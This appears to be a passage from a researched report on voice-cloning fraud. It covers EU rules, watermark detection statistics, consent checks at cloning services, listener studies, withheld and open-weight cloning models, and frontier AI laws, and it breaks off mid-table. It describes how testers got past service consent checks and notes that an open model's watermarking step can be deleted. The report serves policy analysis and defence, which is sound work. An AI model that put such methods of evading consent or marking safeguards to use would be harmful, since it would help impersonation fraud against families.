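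The EU has been much stricter about sexual deepfakes. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems meant to produce realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems made for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. Fraud with cloned voices is just as foreseeable, but under Article 50 a provider whose system can clone anyone's voice only has to mark the output.

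### How an audio watermark works

An audio watermark is a faint pattern that software adds to a recording, quiet enough for the speech to mask it. The simplest watermarks show only that a recording has been marked. Others also carry a short message, often 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 different messages. That could be enough to identify a cloning service, but not to identify every recording it has made.

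Many recent systems use two neural networks, one to hide the pattern and the other to detect it. The developer trains them together and distorts the audio between hiding the pattern and detecting it, for example by compressing the audio or adding noise. The networks learn to use patterns that survive those distortions but may not survive others.

A detector scores how closely the audio matches what a marked recording should contain, and flags the audio as marked if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged marks but also wrongly flags more genuine speech.

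Suppose a detector looks for one particular 16-bit message. In unmarked speech it reads what are in effect random bits, so all 16 will match by chance once in 65,536 tries. Now suppose that a phone line damages marked speech so that the detector misreads each bit with a probability of 10%. It will read all 16 correctly only 19% of the time (0.9 to the power of 16), and will miss most clones unless it tolerates some errors. The table shows what happens if it checks 10 million genuine calls and 100 fraudulent calls that use marked clones:

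| Wrong bits allowed | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10 million genuine calls | Clones caught out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0015% | about 150 | 19 |
| Up to 2 | 0.21% | about 20,900 | 79 |
| Up to 3 | 1.06% | about 106,000 | 93 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.21%, only about one warning in 266 would concern a real clone, because genuine calls are so much more common than fraudulent ones. People would soon learn to ignore the warnings, and a bank or carrier that blocked every flagged call would cut off thousands of innocent callers. With no errors allowed, about one warning in nine would be right, but 81 of the 100 clones would go undetected.

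Lengthening the pattern to 32 bits and allowing up to four errors would cut false alarms from about 20,900 to about 97, and the detector would still catch 79 clones. But a longer mark needs more audio or a stronger signal, and a frightened parent may have only a few seconds. These figures assume one check per call and independent errors. A detector that checked the same call every few seconds would have more chances to be wrong.

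### Whether marks survive

Telephone networks tend to damage audio watermarks. A traditional line discards most sound above about 3,400 hertz, and mobile and internet calls compress speech to save capacity. Researchers have tested many of these effects separately, but less often in real calls.

*P2Mark* (2025) compares its method with two established watermarks, WavMark and AudioSeal, after noise, filtering, compression, resampling, echo and cropping. All three performed poorly with white noise. They also performed poorly when a filter removed the high frequencies, which is worrying because a traditional phone line does much the same. After compression to AAC, a common audio format, WavMark and P2Mark scored a perfect 1.00 for recovering the mark, while AudioSeal scored 0.63.

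Neural codecs pose a newer difficulty. They compress speech into a compact code and use a neural network to rebuild it. The rebuilt speech can sound almost the same but lose the small details that held the watermark. *NeuMark* (2026) points out that a watermark that survives ordinary editing may therefore not survive a neural codec. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) found that many existing watermarks degraded substantially when a model reconstructed the speech. Its proposed method held up better, with slight losses under severe compression or cropping. Cropping can remove the part of the speech that contained the watermark.

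Stronger marks may alter the recording more. The same tests used PESQ, a software measure of how closely processed speech matches the original, with a maximum score of about 4.5. AudioSeal scored 4.37 and the more robust new method scored 3.03. The two scored nearly the same on another software measure, which rates quality without comparing the speech to the original. A listener who has never heard the unmarked version might therefore not notice the change, which would make it acceptable for most uses.

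Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, found that the choice of codecs used in training greatly affected the robustness of watermarks. Training with two codecs that combine heavy compression with high quality gave promising robustness, even against codecs not used in training, and had little effect on sound quality. This is encouraging for regulators because providers must update their marks as the state of the art improves.

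Laboratory tests are still a poor guide to false alarms at national scale. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) uses 2,000 clips of people reading audiobooks, compresses them in several ways, and measures how many marks the detector finds at a fixed false-alarm rate. This is the right design for comparing watermarks, but even if a detector raised no false alarms on 2,000 unmarked clips, its true rate could be as high as about 0.15%, or 15,000 false alarms in 10 million calls. Neither this paper nor *P2Mark* lists a telephone call among its test conditions.

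Re-recording speech from a loudspeaker with a microphone adds echo, room noise and distortion from both devices. This can happen innocently, as when a victim records a suspicious call with a second phone. In a 2025 survey of audio watermarking, Wen and colleagues tested nine systems against 22 kinds of distortion, including physical ones like these, and none withstood all of them. A mark that fails one unusual test could still be useful for most recordings, but a missing mark proves very little about whether a recording is synthetic.

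### Why provenance data does not help on the phone

The other main layer in the EU code is provenance data, which a supplier attaches to a file instead of hiding in the sound. It can record which system made the file and when. A digital signature lets software check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it. The record can hold much more detail than a 16-bit watermark, and a false alarm is very unlikely because the signature is either valid or not.

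But the record has to travel with the file, and Mondaq's *Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, an article on the draft code, notes that metadata can disappear when someone copies, reformats or re-uploads content, which is why the code also requires a watermark. If a fraudster plays a clip into a telephone call, the network carries only the sound, and any provenance data stays on the fraudster's computer. Live video meetings have the same problem. Of the two layers, only the watermark could reach a victim like DeStefano or the Arup employee.

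### What a mark is worth against fraud

A mark can stop a fraudulent call only if the fraudster uses a tool whose supplier complies, the mark survives the network, and someone checks for it and warns the victim before any money moves. The third condition is currently the least likely to be met. The caller ID system that US carriers use does not examine the voice, and none of the four sets of marking rules requires a telephone company to look for watermarks. The EU guidelines encourage, but do not require, companies that only transmit other people's content to preserve the marks.

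The Commission also interprets detection as something a person chooses to do, so a provider meets the requirement if a tool is available when someone wants to verify a recording. However, a parent frightened by a scam call is unlikely to hang up to look for one.

A phone could check for watermarks automatically. The Commission would like detectors to run on people's own devices, which would avoid sending private conversations to a carrier or software company. But suppliers use different watermarks, so a phone would need a detector for each one unless there were a common standard. Until there is one, the guidelines allow suppliers to rely on their own detectors, provided the detectors work with other companies' tools.

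Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would not show whether a call was fraudulent. If 1% of 10 million calls used AI voices lawfully, for pharmacy reminders for example, it would flag 100,000 harmless calls. Warnings would be more useful if they also depended on context, such as whether a synthetic voice claims to be a relative and asks for bail money.

Fraudsters can also choose tools that do not mark their output. Some suppliers will ignore the rules, and people who run open-weight models may be able to skip the marking step. *P2Mark* proposes building the mark into the model's parameters, which would make it harder to leave out. As marks become more common, people may become more likely to treat unmarked speech as genuine, which would help fraudsters who avoid marking.

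Supporters of marking can fairly reply that a mark can be useful without interrupting a call. It can help investigators afterwards if they have a recording, as they did of the fake Biden message and of the voicemail that imitated a Florida police officer. If a watermark survived, investigators could use it to identify the cloning service within seconds, without the audio analysis that the Biden recording needed. The service could then search its records for the customer. It could also learn from the watermark that its tools were being misused, which it rarely can from victims' vague complaints.

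How far investigators can trace a marked recording depends on the law. In China, the reference number in the metadata can identify a file and, through the service's records, a verified user. In the EU, the Commission does not want marks to process information about who created the content, so a mark would normally identify only the service. Investigators would have to ask the service for its account records, and a false name or stolen payment card could end the search. In most family emergency scams, there is no recording to examine.

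Marks are more promising on platforms. A social media company receives a fake celebrity advertisement as a file and can scan it before anyone sees it, and a few seconds' delay does no harm. False alarms matter less because staff can review a flagged advertisement, but they could not do this during a call. Investment fraud makes up most of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures, although not all of it begins with an advertisement.

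China already requires platforms to check for marks, India requires large platforms to verify what users declare, and California will require checks for provenance data from January. EU law requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks on their services and suggests labelling deepfakes as one way to do so. If a marked video advertisement shows a famous investor and comes from a new account, the platform has good reason to ask for proof of permission before accepting payment. The mark alone would not prove fraud, since honest advertisers also use AI.

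## What cloning services check before copying a voice

A cloning service can refuse to copy a voice until the customer shows that the speaker has agreed, whereas a watermark helps only after the clone has been made. No US federal law clearly requires general-purpose services to check for consent, so companies decide for themselves how much to check, and several take the customer's word.

### Seven possible checks

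Voice-cloning services can first check who a customer is when the customer opens an account. An email address is almost no help, because anyone can create one under any name. A payment card is more useful, since a bank has usually checked who holds it, and police who trace a recording to the service may then get a real name. Brookman (2025), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, testimony to the Senate for Consumer Reports, recommended collecting card details for this reason. The check may deter an amateur, but a professional fraudster may well have a stolen card. It also doesn't show whose voice the customer plans to copy.

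A consent check is meant to confirm that the speaker has agreed to have their voice copied. The weakest version is a box to tick, which stops only people who are unwilling to lie, though it gives the company grounds to close an account later. A stronger version requires the speaker to read aloud a sentence that the service has just chosen. A fraudster who has found someone's voice on social media is unlikely to have a recording of that person saying those words.

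To verify spoken consent, the software has to check that the words match the required sentence, that the voice matches the sample, and that a live person is speaking. A strict voice match will reject some honest customers with a cold or a cheap microphone, while a looser one will let similar voices through. *Voice Cloning with Consent*, a design from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, recommends naming the cloning model in the consent sentence and accepting sound only from a microphone, not from an uploaded file. It acknowledges that another speech generator could still produce the sentence.

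A fraudster who uses a cloned voice to fake the consent sentence a service requires gains little, because they already have a working clone and get at most a better one. The bigger problem is that a fraudster turned away by one service can make the first clone at a less careful competitor. The value of a consent check therefore depends on how many other services have one.

A service can also keep a list of public figures and compare each new voice with it. This could stop a fake celebrity from promoting an investment club, or another fake president from telling people not to vote. It doesn't protect people like Jennifer DeStefano's daughter, whose voices wouldn't be on the list.

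Script screening checks what the copied voice will say, regardless of whose voice it is. Software can flag phrases common in scams, such as an urgent request for bail money, and either block the recording or send it to staff. But fraudsters can reword their scripts, and a crime novel or a bank's training course may legitimately contain the same phrases. A fraudster who converts their own voice during a call has no script to submit, so the service would have to transcribe and judge the speech in real time.

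The next two checks apply to the finished recording. The service can watermark its output so that it can recognise it later, although watermarks have limits. It can also offer a public detector, where anyone can upload a recording to check whether that company's tools made it. A negative result is easy to misread, because another company's software may have made the clone.

Finally, a service can ban a customer and report them to the police. A ban usually comes after the harm, and it prevents further harm only if the company recognises the customer when they return. A service that collected only an email address will struggle to do that and will have little to tell the police.

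Consent checks are also irrelevant to fraud that uses a ready-made voice. ElevenLabs offers thousands of these, including hundreds it markets as "flirty", as Senator Maggie Hassan pointed out in a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress. A romance scammer can use any attractive voice, so does not need to clone a particular person's. Only the checks on accounts, scripts and finished recordings can make that fraud harder.

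### The Consumer Reports test of six services

In March 2025 Consumer Reports published an assessment of voice-cloning tools from Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. It chose companies whose tools were free or cheap and whose safeguards varied. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice with each tool, using publicly available audio. According to Brookman, they succeeded easily with four of the six, which required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the customer had the right to copy the voice.

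| Service | What it required as proof of consent | Was a name or email enough to sign up? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | The customer's word | No | Easily cloned |
| Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify | The customer's word | Yes | Easily cloned |
| Resemble AI | Audio recorded in real time | No | Cloned from a played recording, but unconvincingly |
| Descript | A recorded consent statement | Yes | Not easily cloned, though another tool could forge the statement |

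Resemble AI's check did not establish that a live person was speaking, so the researchers got past it with a recording. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) reports that the researchers did not find the clone "compelling". The safeguard therefore made the clone worse without preventing it, which may still help protect targets who know the speaker's voice well, such as the speaker's mother. NBC Miami rated Descript's consent statement as the only one of the six safeguards that was somewhat effective.

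Descript had the best consent check but one of the weakest identity checks, so a fraudster would have had trouble copying a stranger's voice there but could have stayed almost anonymous. ElevenLabs asked for more at sign-up and charged $5, but it took the customer's word about consent. A fraudster could therefore have copied the voice at once, though the payment record might have helped investigators afterwards.

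The study was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that it relied partly on what the companies reported about themselves and that some did not reply. These limits matter little for the main finding, because one easy success is enough to show that a service does not prevent cloning without consent. But the test does not show how often criminals use these six products, or how quickly each company would have noticed a fraudulent account.

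An earlier investigation, by the news outlet Proof in 2024, similarly found that most of the eight cloning platforms it examined made little or no attempt to confirm that the person whose voice was being copied had agreed.

Consumer Reports recommended all the checks above except the last, bans with reports to the police. It also suggested that companies consider having staff supervise the cloning, and settle by contract who is liable for misuse. Supervision would probably stop more fraud than any automatic check, because staff can ask why a customer wants a particular voice, but it would end the cheap, instant service that most of these companies sell.

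### The companies' own accounts

ElevenLabs has given one of the fuller public answers. It told Consumer Reports that it screened customers, used a "voice CAPTCHA", blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures through a system called No-Go Voices, and was adding signed metadata to its audio, according to Biometric Update's *'Hi mom, it's me'*. (A CAPTCHA is a test meant to tell people from software, and the voice version asks the customer to read a passage aloud.)

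This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' experience, because they cloned a colleague's voice at ElevenLabs without encountering any technical check on consent. Most likely, the company used the voice CAPTCHA for some kinds of clone but not others. If so, a fraudster could avoid the check by choosing a kind that didn't require it. The blocked list would not have helped either, because the colleague was presumably not famous enough to be on it.

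ElevenLabs also supplies synthetic speech to Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection. Reality Defender says it has received more than 295 hours of speech, about a fifth of its training data. Unlike a watermark check, a detector trained on a service's voices may recognise them even if no watermark survives. Reality Defender also reports a tenfold improvement in how efficiently it generates data, but this figure does not measure how many fakes it catches.

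ElevenLabs' answer, as Biometric Update reports it, does not include a count of refused clones or closed accounts. The company's list of blocked public figures has "hundreds" of names, but that number doesn't show how often the block works.

Less information is available about the other services. Speechify did not answer Consumer Reports' questions, according to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Microsoft had held back an earlier cloning tool for fear of misuse, but by August 2025 it was offering one that needed only a few seconds of speech and worked in more than 100 languages. Microsoft's policies require the speaker's consent, but Biometric Update's *Voice cloning tools give rise to cacophony of impersonation fraud* calls the company's plans for enforcing them an open question.

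### Senator Hassan's letters

On 16 April 2026 Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to ElevenLabs, LOVO, Speechify and VEED, a video company that also offers synthetic voices. The letters are part of an inquiry into scams that also covers federal agencies, satellite internet providers and dating platforms, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026).

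Hassan represents New Hampshire, where voters received the fake Biden calls, and her letters describe further cases there. In 2025 a court imprisoned a New York man for his part in taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families, and victims said they had heard a loved one's voice. In 2024 police in Merrimack County investigated dozens of similar calls, including one that cost a resident $5,000. As in most such cases, the belief that AI was involved appears to come mainly from what people heard on the calls.

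Hassan's letter to ElevenLabs contains ten numbered questions, several of them about results rather than policies. She asks how many customers the company has banned for fraud and how it stops them from coming back. She also asks how many attempts at cloning without consent it has detected, and how many of those it detected only after the clone existed. That last figure would be especially revealing, since by then the clone may already have been used in a scam call. Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny* notes that her questions about scam phrases closely follow Consumer Reports' recommendation.

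She asks ElevenLabs for the success rate of its efforts to block "no-go" voices in real time, but the company may be unable to calculate it accurately because it can count only the attempts it knows about. Suppose customers tried to clone 1,000 no-go voices, and the software stopped 600, staff found another 100 later, and nobody noticed the other 300. The company would calculate a success rate of 86% (600 out of 700), when the true rate was 60%. An outside tester who submitted 1,000 known no-go voices could measure the rate directly.

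Hassan also asks how ElevenLabs prevents misuse of voices that sound like children. The company's terms prohibit cloning a minor's voice, but its library has offered a "school boy" voice. A caller who claims to have kidnapped a child could use such a voice without cloning anyone's.

Companies do not have to answer a letter of this kind. None of the four appears to have published a reply, and any numbers they gave Hassan privately have not yet informed the public debate. LOVO filed for liquidation six weeks after she wrote to it. Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026) suggests that such letters can be a sign of where lawmakers may act next.

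### The complaint against Speechify

Cliff Weitzman, who has dyslexia, founded Speechify as a tool for reading text aloud. It now offers more than 1,000 voices in over 60 languages, including licensed voices such as Snoop Dogg's, and lets customers clone voices of their choice.

On 27 July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate the company. Students at UCLA's law school had helped to prepare the complaint and test the product. They opened free and paid accounts, and tried to clone both a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his voice. The Consumer Federation of America reports failures at almost every stage:

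- Signing up required only an email address, and the testers found no check on the customer's name.
- Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read, but accepted a recording of different words. Customers could also skip the script by uploading a file.
- The testers cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and made it repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocalls.
- The software read out scam scripts about an unpaid parcel fee, gift cards for a boss, a tax debt and a grandchild in jail, without a warning.
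- Cloning required a paid plan, starting at $19 a month, but customers could then use the cloned voice in the free product.

Speechify's terms prohibit deceptive clones made without the speaker's explicit consent. Its privacy policy states that employees do not monitor what users create, so the company would usually learn of a violation only if someone complained. Its marketing also undercuts the rule. The website promised that customers could "clone anyone's voice in seconds", and a company blog post recommended an imitation of Barack Obama for pranks.

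The script mentioned in the complaint may be new, since Consumer Reports described only a declaration by the customer at Speechify in 2025. If Speechify added the script afterwards, it left out the step that makes a script effective as a consent check, which is comparing what the speaker says with the text on the screen.

The Consumer Federation uses this to argue that Speechify deceives its customers, because a person asked to read a script would assume that the software checks the reading. It also argues that cloning without proper checks is unfair to the people whose voices are copied, because they cannot protect themselves and better checks would cost the company little. The complaint adds claims under state laws, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

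Neither argument is certain to persuade the current FTC. On unfairness, the complaint mostly describes what victims of impersonation "may suffer", but when the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr, it wanted better evidence that injury was likely. The deception argument avoids that problem, but it covers only Speechify's own users. Someone who is called by a cloned voice has never seen the script, and a fraudster who discovers that the script does not work has hardly been misled. The FTC would therefore have to decide that the false impression mattered to honest customers when they chose the service.

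The Consumer Federation campaigns for regulation and wanted to find weaknesses, but its test results are harder to dismiss because anyone with an account could repeat most of the tests. Winters, the group's AI director, told senators on the day of the complaint that Speechify was still easy to abuse. The company does not appear to have answered the complaint publicly, and no regulator has announced a case.

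### The FTC's Voice Cloning Challenge

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already tried to encourage technical solutions with a prize. In March 2023 it warned families about cloned voices in emergency scams, but IAPP's *A view from DC* noted months later that it had still brought no case over voice cloning. In November 2023 the FTC announced the Voice Cloning Challenge, a public competition for ways to prevent, detect or monitor the misuse of cloned voices.

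In April 2024 the FTC named three winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge, who shared $35,000. It also gave a non-cash award to Pindrop, the audio analysis company that had traced the fake Biden recording.

| Entry | Idea | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI Detect (OmniSpeech) | Software on phones and other devices that tells synthetic speech from real speech | Device makers or phone companies to install it |
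| DeFake (Washington University in St. Louis) | Tiny distortions in a recording that make the voice hard to clone | Speakers to treat recordings before posting them |
| OriginStory (Arizona State University) | A microphone that confirms a living person is speaking and marks the recording | New hardware |
| Pindrop | Software that scores a call every two seconds for signs of cloning | Banks, call centres or phone companies to buy it |

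None of these ideas required a cloning service to refuse a customer. Three of them help people judge speech they receive. DeFake acts before cloning, but potential victims have to apply it themselves, it cannot protect recordings already online, and it may stop working if developers train models to ignore the distortions.

OriginStory could be adapted into a better consent check. If a service accepted consent only from a microphone that had confirmed a living speaker, nobody could pass the check by playing a recording. But few customers would buy special equipment to open a $5 account, and a service that required it would lose them to competitors with looser checks.

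Pindrop had the easiest route to adoption because it already sold fraud detection to businesses. It has since helped the chipmaker Nvidia control an Nvidia feature that clones a voice from a short sample, according to Biometric Update. No major cloning service is publicly known to have built DeFake or OriginStory into its checks. The competition provided some money and attention but required no one to adopt the winning tools. The FTC's proposal to make suppliers liable might have created a market for such tools, but it was gone by the end of 2024.

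### What has moved the companies

So far, cloning services have tightened their checks most often after bad publicity. In January 2023, users of an online forum used ElevenLabs' new software to make cloned celebrity voices say offensive things, and the company soon limited cloning to paying customers. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, it began blocking the voices of leading political candidates. The timing does not prove that publicity caused these changes, but both addressed abuse that had just embarrassed the company.

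Publicity also tends to protect the people whose cases attract it. A fake president gets wide news coverage, so services add the president's voice to a list of voices they block. A family's loss can rarely be traced to a particular company, so no company has to explain itself. Even direct criticism can fail to change a company's checks. Speechify still relied on the customer's word when the complaint against it came, 16 months after the Consumer Reports study.

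The law has probably done more to get services to mark AI-generated audio than to make them check for consent. ElevenLabs was already adding signed metadata in March 2025, after the EU had adopted its marking requirement but well before the requirement applied. No comparable rule in European or American law requires a service to confirm that the speaker agreed to be cloned. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* argues that weak safeguards may already violate American consumer protection law, but the companies have little reason to act on that argument until a regulator tests it in court.

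The voice actors' lawsuits against Lovo and ElevenLabs created a different incentive: to license stock voices properly. An anonymous customer also joined the case against Lovo (Lehrman and Sage, *Amended Class Action Complaint*). Businesses that buy voice-overs want to be sure they can legally use them, so suppliers have a commercial reason to document consent for the voices they sell. They have much less reason to question a customer who uploads a voice for a single phone call.

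Commercial interests may also explain why Descript checked more carefully than its rivals. It mainly sells software for editing podcasts and videos, and many of its customers clone their own voices to correct mistakes without re-recording. Reading a consent statement takes them less than a minute. A service that advertises the ability to copy anyone has more sales to lose by asking for proof.

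## Whether the ability to clone voices has been limited

A cloning service that checks for consent stops little fraud if fraudsters can get the same tool elsewhere. Since 2023, cloning tools have become faster, more expressive and easier to get. None of the laws described so far requires developers to remove cloning from general-purpose speech models. OpenAI and Microsoft voluntarily withheld some models, but both now sell cloning to approved customers, and other models that can clone voices are free to download.

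### What the tools could do in 2023 and in 2026

The audio sample that a voice-cloning tool needs has hardly shrunk since 2023, because it was already short. Some people claimed that year that a few seconds were enough. OpenAI's Voice Engine used 15 seconds in 2024. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026), the announcement of a model released in June, recommends between 5 and 60 seconds.

The entry price has not changed much either. Farid put it at $5 a month in 2023, and ElevenLabs still charged about that in 2025. For developers who pay by volume, IT Brief UK gives a starting price of $22 per million characters for MAI-Voice-1, the model before MAI-Voice-2. At that rate, a one-minute script of about 900 characters would cost about two cents.

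The larger changes are in range and speed. MAI-Voice-1 spoke only English, while its successor covers 15 languages and lets customers mark text as sad, whispered or excited. In 2023, Farid doubted that software could reproduce the voice of a terrified child. Developers are clearly working on emotion, though an "excited" setting is still some way from sobbing.

Speech models are also now fast enough for live conversation. A small model that Microsoft published in December 2025 starts speaking about 300 milliseconds after it receives text. A fraudster could use a chatbot to answer questions in a cloned voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which an automated caller, ViKing, got sensitive information out of people at substantial rates.

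### What listeners can still hear

An impersonation works only if the victim accepts the voice as a particular person's. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid tested this by cloning the voices of 220 Americans with ElevenLabs' instant tool. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, without mentioning AI, and asked whether both clips were of the same person. The median listener said yes to 83% of the pairs that matched a real voice with its clone. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11% for clips of two people with similar voices.

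*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reports a larger test with 1,290 listeners, 100 public figures and a newer commercial tool. Listeners accepted a clone as its source 59% of the time. They also struggled with genuine speech, matching two real recordings of one person 69% of the time and wrongly matching two different people 26% of the time. The rate for clones was therefore about three-quarters of the way from the rate for different people to the rate for the same person (33 of 43 percentage points), compared with about four-fifths in the earlier study (72 of 89). The two tests differ too much to show whether clones improved in between.

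In most of Tang and Groh's trials, the listener could not name the speaker, but a mother knows her daughter's voice. She might notice small faults in a clone that a stranger would miss. However, people who know a speaker are also less likely to mistake two genuine recordings of the same voice for two different people, so she might be more likely to accept a clone that sounds slightly off.

Other studies told listeners that some voices were synthetic and asked which. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, ran three experiments with 50 people each in October 2024. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, used an online game with speech from 138 systems and compared the results with a similar game from 2021. Guessing would score 50% in each column:

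| Study | Listeners | Synthetic voices recognised as AI | Real voices recognised as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues, second test | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones, generic AI voices and real voices | 50 | 30% (clones only) | 72% |
| Müller and Choong, 2021 game | 472 | 73% | 73% |
| Müller and Choong, 2026 game | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

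In both of Lavan and colleagues' experiments with voice clones, listeners called clones human about as often as they did real people. They did much better with generic AI voices, which don't copy a specific person. The researchers had removed breaths, background noise and stumbles from all the recordings, which may have taken away useful clues. Barrington and colleagues found that listeners did better with longer clips and unscripted speech.

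Müller and Choong's steady score on fakes hides a difference between systems. Players spotted 75% of fakes from one older type of system, but only 61% from commercial services and 66% from models that generate speech the way a chatbot generates text, a design common among open models. The bigger change was in how players treated genuine recordings, which they had become more likely to call fake. Doubt of that kind protects people from fraud, but it could also lead a father to hang up on a daughter who really has had an accident. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells voice cloning, though the researchers have published their data.)

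Only Bhatti and colleagues used scam scripts. Their 22 participants classified 37.5% of 16 clips correctly, which is worse than guessing. That score may depend on the particular voices, because the study used only two AI voices and two human speakers. Neither AI voice was a clone. The more useful finding is that people were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

Practice helps people recognize AI voices a little at best. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the answer after every clip, improved from 67% accuracy in their first five rounds to 71% after 15. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at telling the voices apart. None of these studies tested a frightened relative on a telephone line, who would probably do worse, so a family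 password is better protection than careful listening.

### The models that companies held back

OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022 and used it for the preset voices in ChatGPT. In March 2024 it announced that the model could also clone voices, but that only a small group of partners could use this feature. OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gives the potential for misuse as the reason, and notes that the risks were on people's minds in an election year. OpenAI urged banks to stop using voices to verify customers, and cited its "voluntary commitments" on AI safety but no law. The FTC had proposed its supplier clause six weeks earlier, and the prospect of liability may have encouraged caution, though OpenAI did not mention this.

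The same policy applied to GPT-4o, which takes in and produces speech directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) says that GPT-4o would be restricted to preset voices recorded by actors. This limited what customers could do, but the model could still imitate people. In tests before the release, it occasionally imitated the user's voice, so OpenAI added software to stop the output when the voice differed from the chosen preset.

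OpenAI limited its new audio models to preset voices when it released them in 2025, though it was already exploring custom voices for developers. That December, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to cloning for "eligible customers". OpenAI's current guide requires the speaker to record a fixed sentence of consent, and the system rejects a sample that doesn't match it. Customers must also go through OpenAI's sales team to get access.

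Microsoft also said it had no plans to release VALL-E 2, a voice-cloning model its researchers described in 2024. The model could copy a voice from a few seconds of speech. On two standard sets of recordings, it scored at least as well as real speech for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls the model "purely a research project" and warns that people could use it to impersonate a speaker or fool voice identification. *VALL-E Family* recommends that any real-world version include a way to confirm the speaker's approval and a detector for synthetic speech.

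Two years later Microsoft was selling MAI-Voice-2, which clones a voice from a similarly short sample. In Microsoft's own tests, 45.5% of listeners preferred the generated speech and 44% preferred real recordings. Customers must apply for access to cloning, and Microsoft promises that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible", but its announcement includes no test results to support that promise.

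No law required these companies to wait or stopped them from selling later. The delay had some value because it kept two capable tools away from anonymous customers, and the eventual products had consent checks that several smaller services lacked. But ElevenLabs sold instant cloning throughout, so a fraudster did not need either company's model.

### VibeVoice and the copies that remain

Microsoft was less cautious with VibeVoice, an open-weight model that can clone a voice from a reference clip and produce up to 90 minutes of conversation. The company published it on 25 August 2025, and the weights of a larger version followed a day later. On 5 September Microsoft announced that it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but did not say what they had done. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) says the company removed the code because responsible use of AI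 is one of its principles. Here too, the company did not cite a legal duty.

An earlier version of the notice, preserved in a copy of Microsoft's page, said that the project would stay disabled until Microsoft was confident that such use was "no longer possible". Closing a web page could not achieve that, because users had made a backup by 4 September, according to the backup's timeline (GitHub, 2025). The larger model was still available nearly a year later, and Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)* includes instructions for cloning a voice with it. Microsoft itself left the smaller version's weights online, and in mid-2026 its *VibeVoice* collection on Hugging Face showed about 35,000 downloads of that version.

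VibeVoice's MIT licence makes its release practically irreversible. It lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the software, and has no clause for revoking that permission. A government could order a website to delete its copy, but to remove the rest it would have to find every private computer that holds one. The model runs without a connection to Microsoft, so the company cannot switch it off or require an update.

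For the same reason, new rules mostly affect models released after the rules take effect. California's coming rule for hosting websites may make unmarked models harder to find, but it won't affect copies that fraudsters already have.

VibeVoice came with safeguards, which its model page describes as a spoken disclaimer in every recording, a hidden watermark and a log of requests. The page also prohibits cloning a voice without recorded consent, and gives ransom as an example of misuse. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models*, a page that offers copies of the model, states that these protections are part of the weights. This is very unlikely to be true of the log, since a model running on someone's own computer has nowhere to send it. A fraudster can cut the spoken disclaimer out of a recording in seconds, but the watermark is harder to remove.

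Other developers have released open cloning models and kept them available. Resemble AI published Chatterbox in May 2025, also under the MIT licence. Its code adds a watermark after generating the speech, so a user who can edit the code can remove the watermarking step. In January 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-TTS under a similarly permissive licence. It supports ten languages and can clone a voice from about three seconds of audio.

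Microsoft's next open speech model shows that a developer can publish weights and still make cloning harder. The real-time version, released in December 2025, comes with a set of voices that Microsoft has converted into the model's internal format, and it does not accept new recordings. Microsoft said this was to reduce the risk of deepfakes and keep the delay short, and asked anyone who wanted another voice to get in touch. This version had about 649,000 downloads on Hugging Face, far more than the version that can clone voices. Many users evidently don't need cloning, although the comparison is rough because Microsoft had withdrawn the other version's code. A skilled user might find a way around the restriction, but an ordinary fraudster would probably choose another model.

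### Why the laws on advanced AI leave out this fraud

Since 2025, California, New York and the European Union have adopted rules for developers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models (frontier models). These rules mainly address disasters, and they don't cover voice-cloning fraud because the models used for it, and the amount stolen in each case, are too small.

| Rule | Models covered | Minimum financial harm | Closest the rule comes to fraud |
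|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | More than $1 billion in one incident | Theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | $1 billion | A crime by a model acting without meaningful human involvement |
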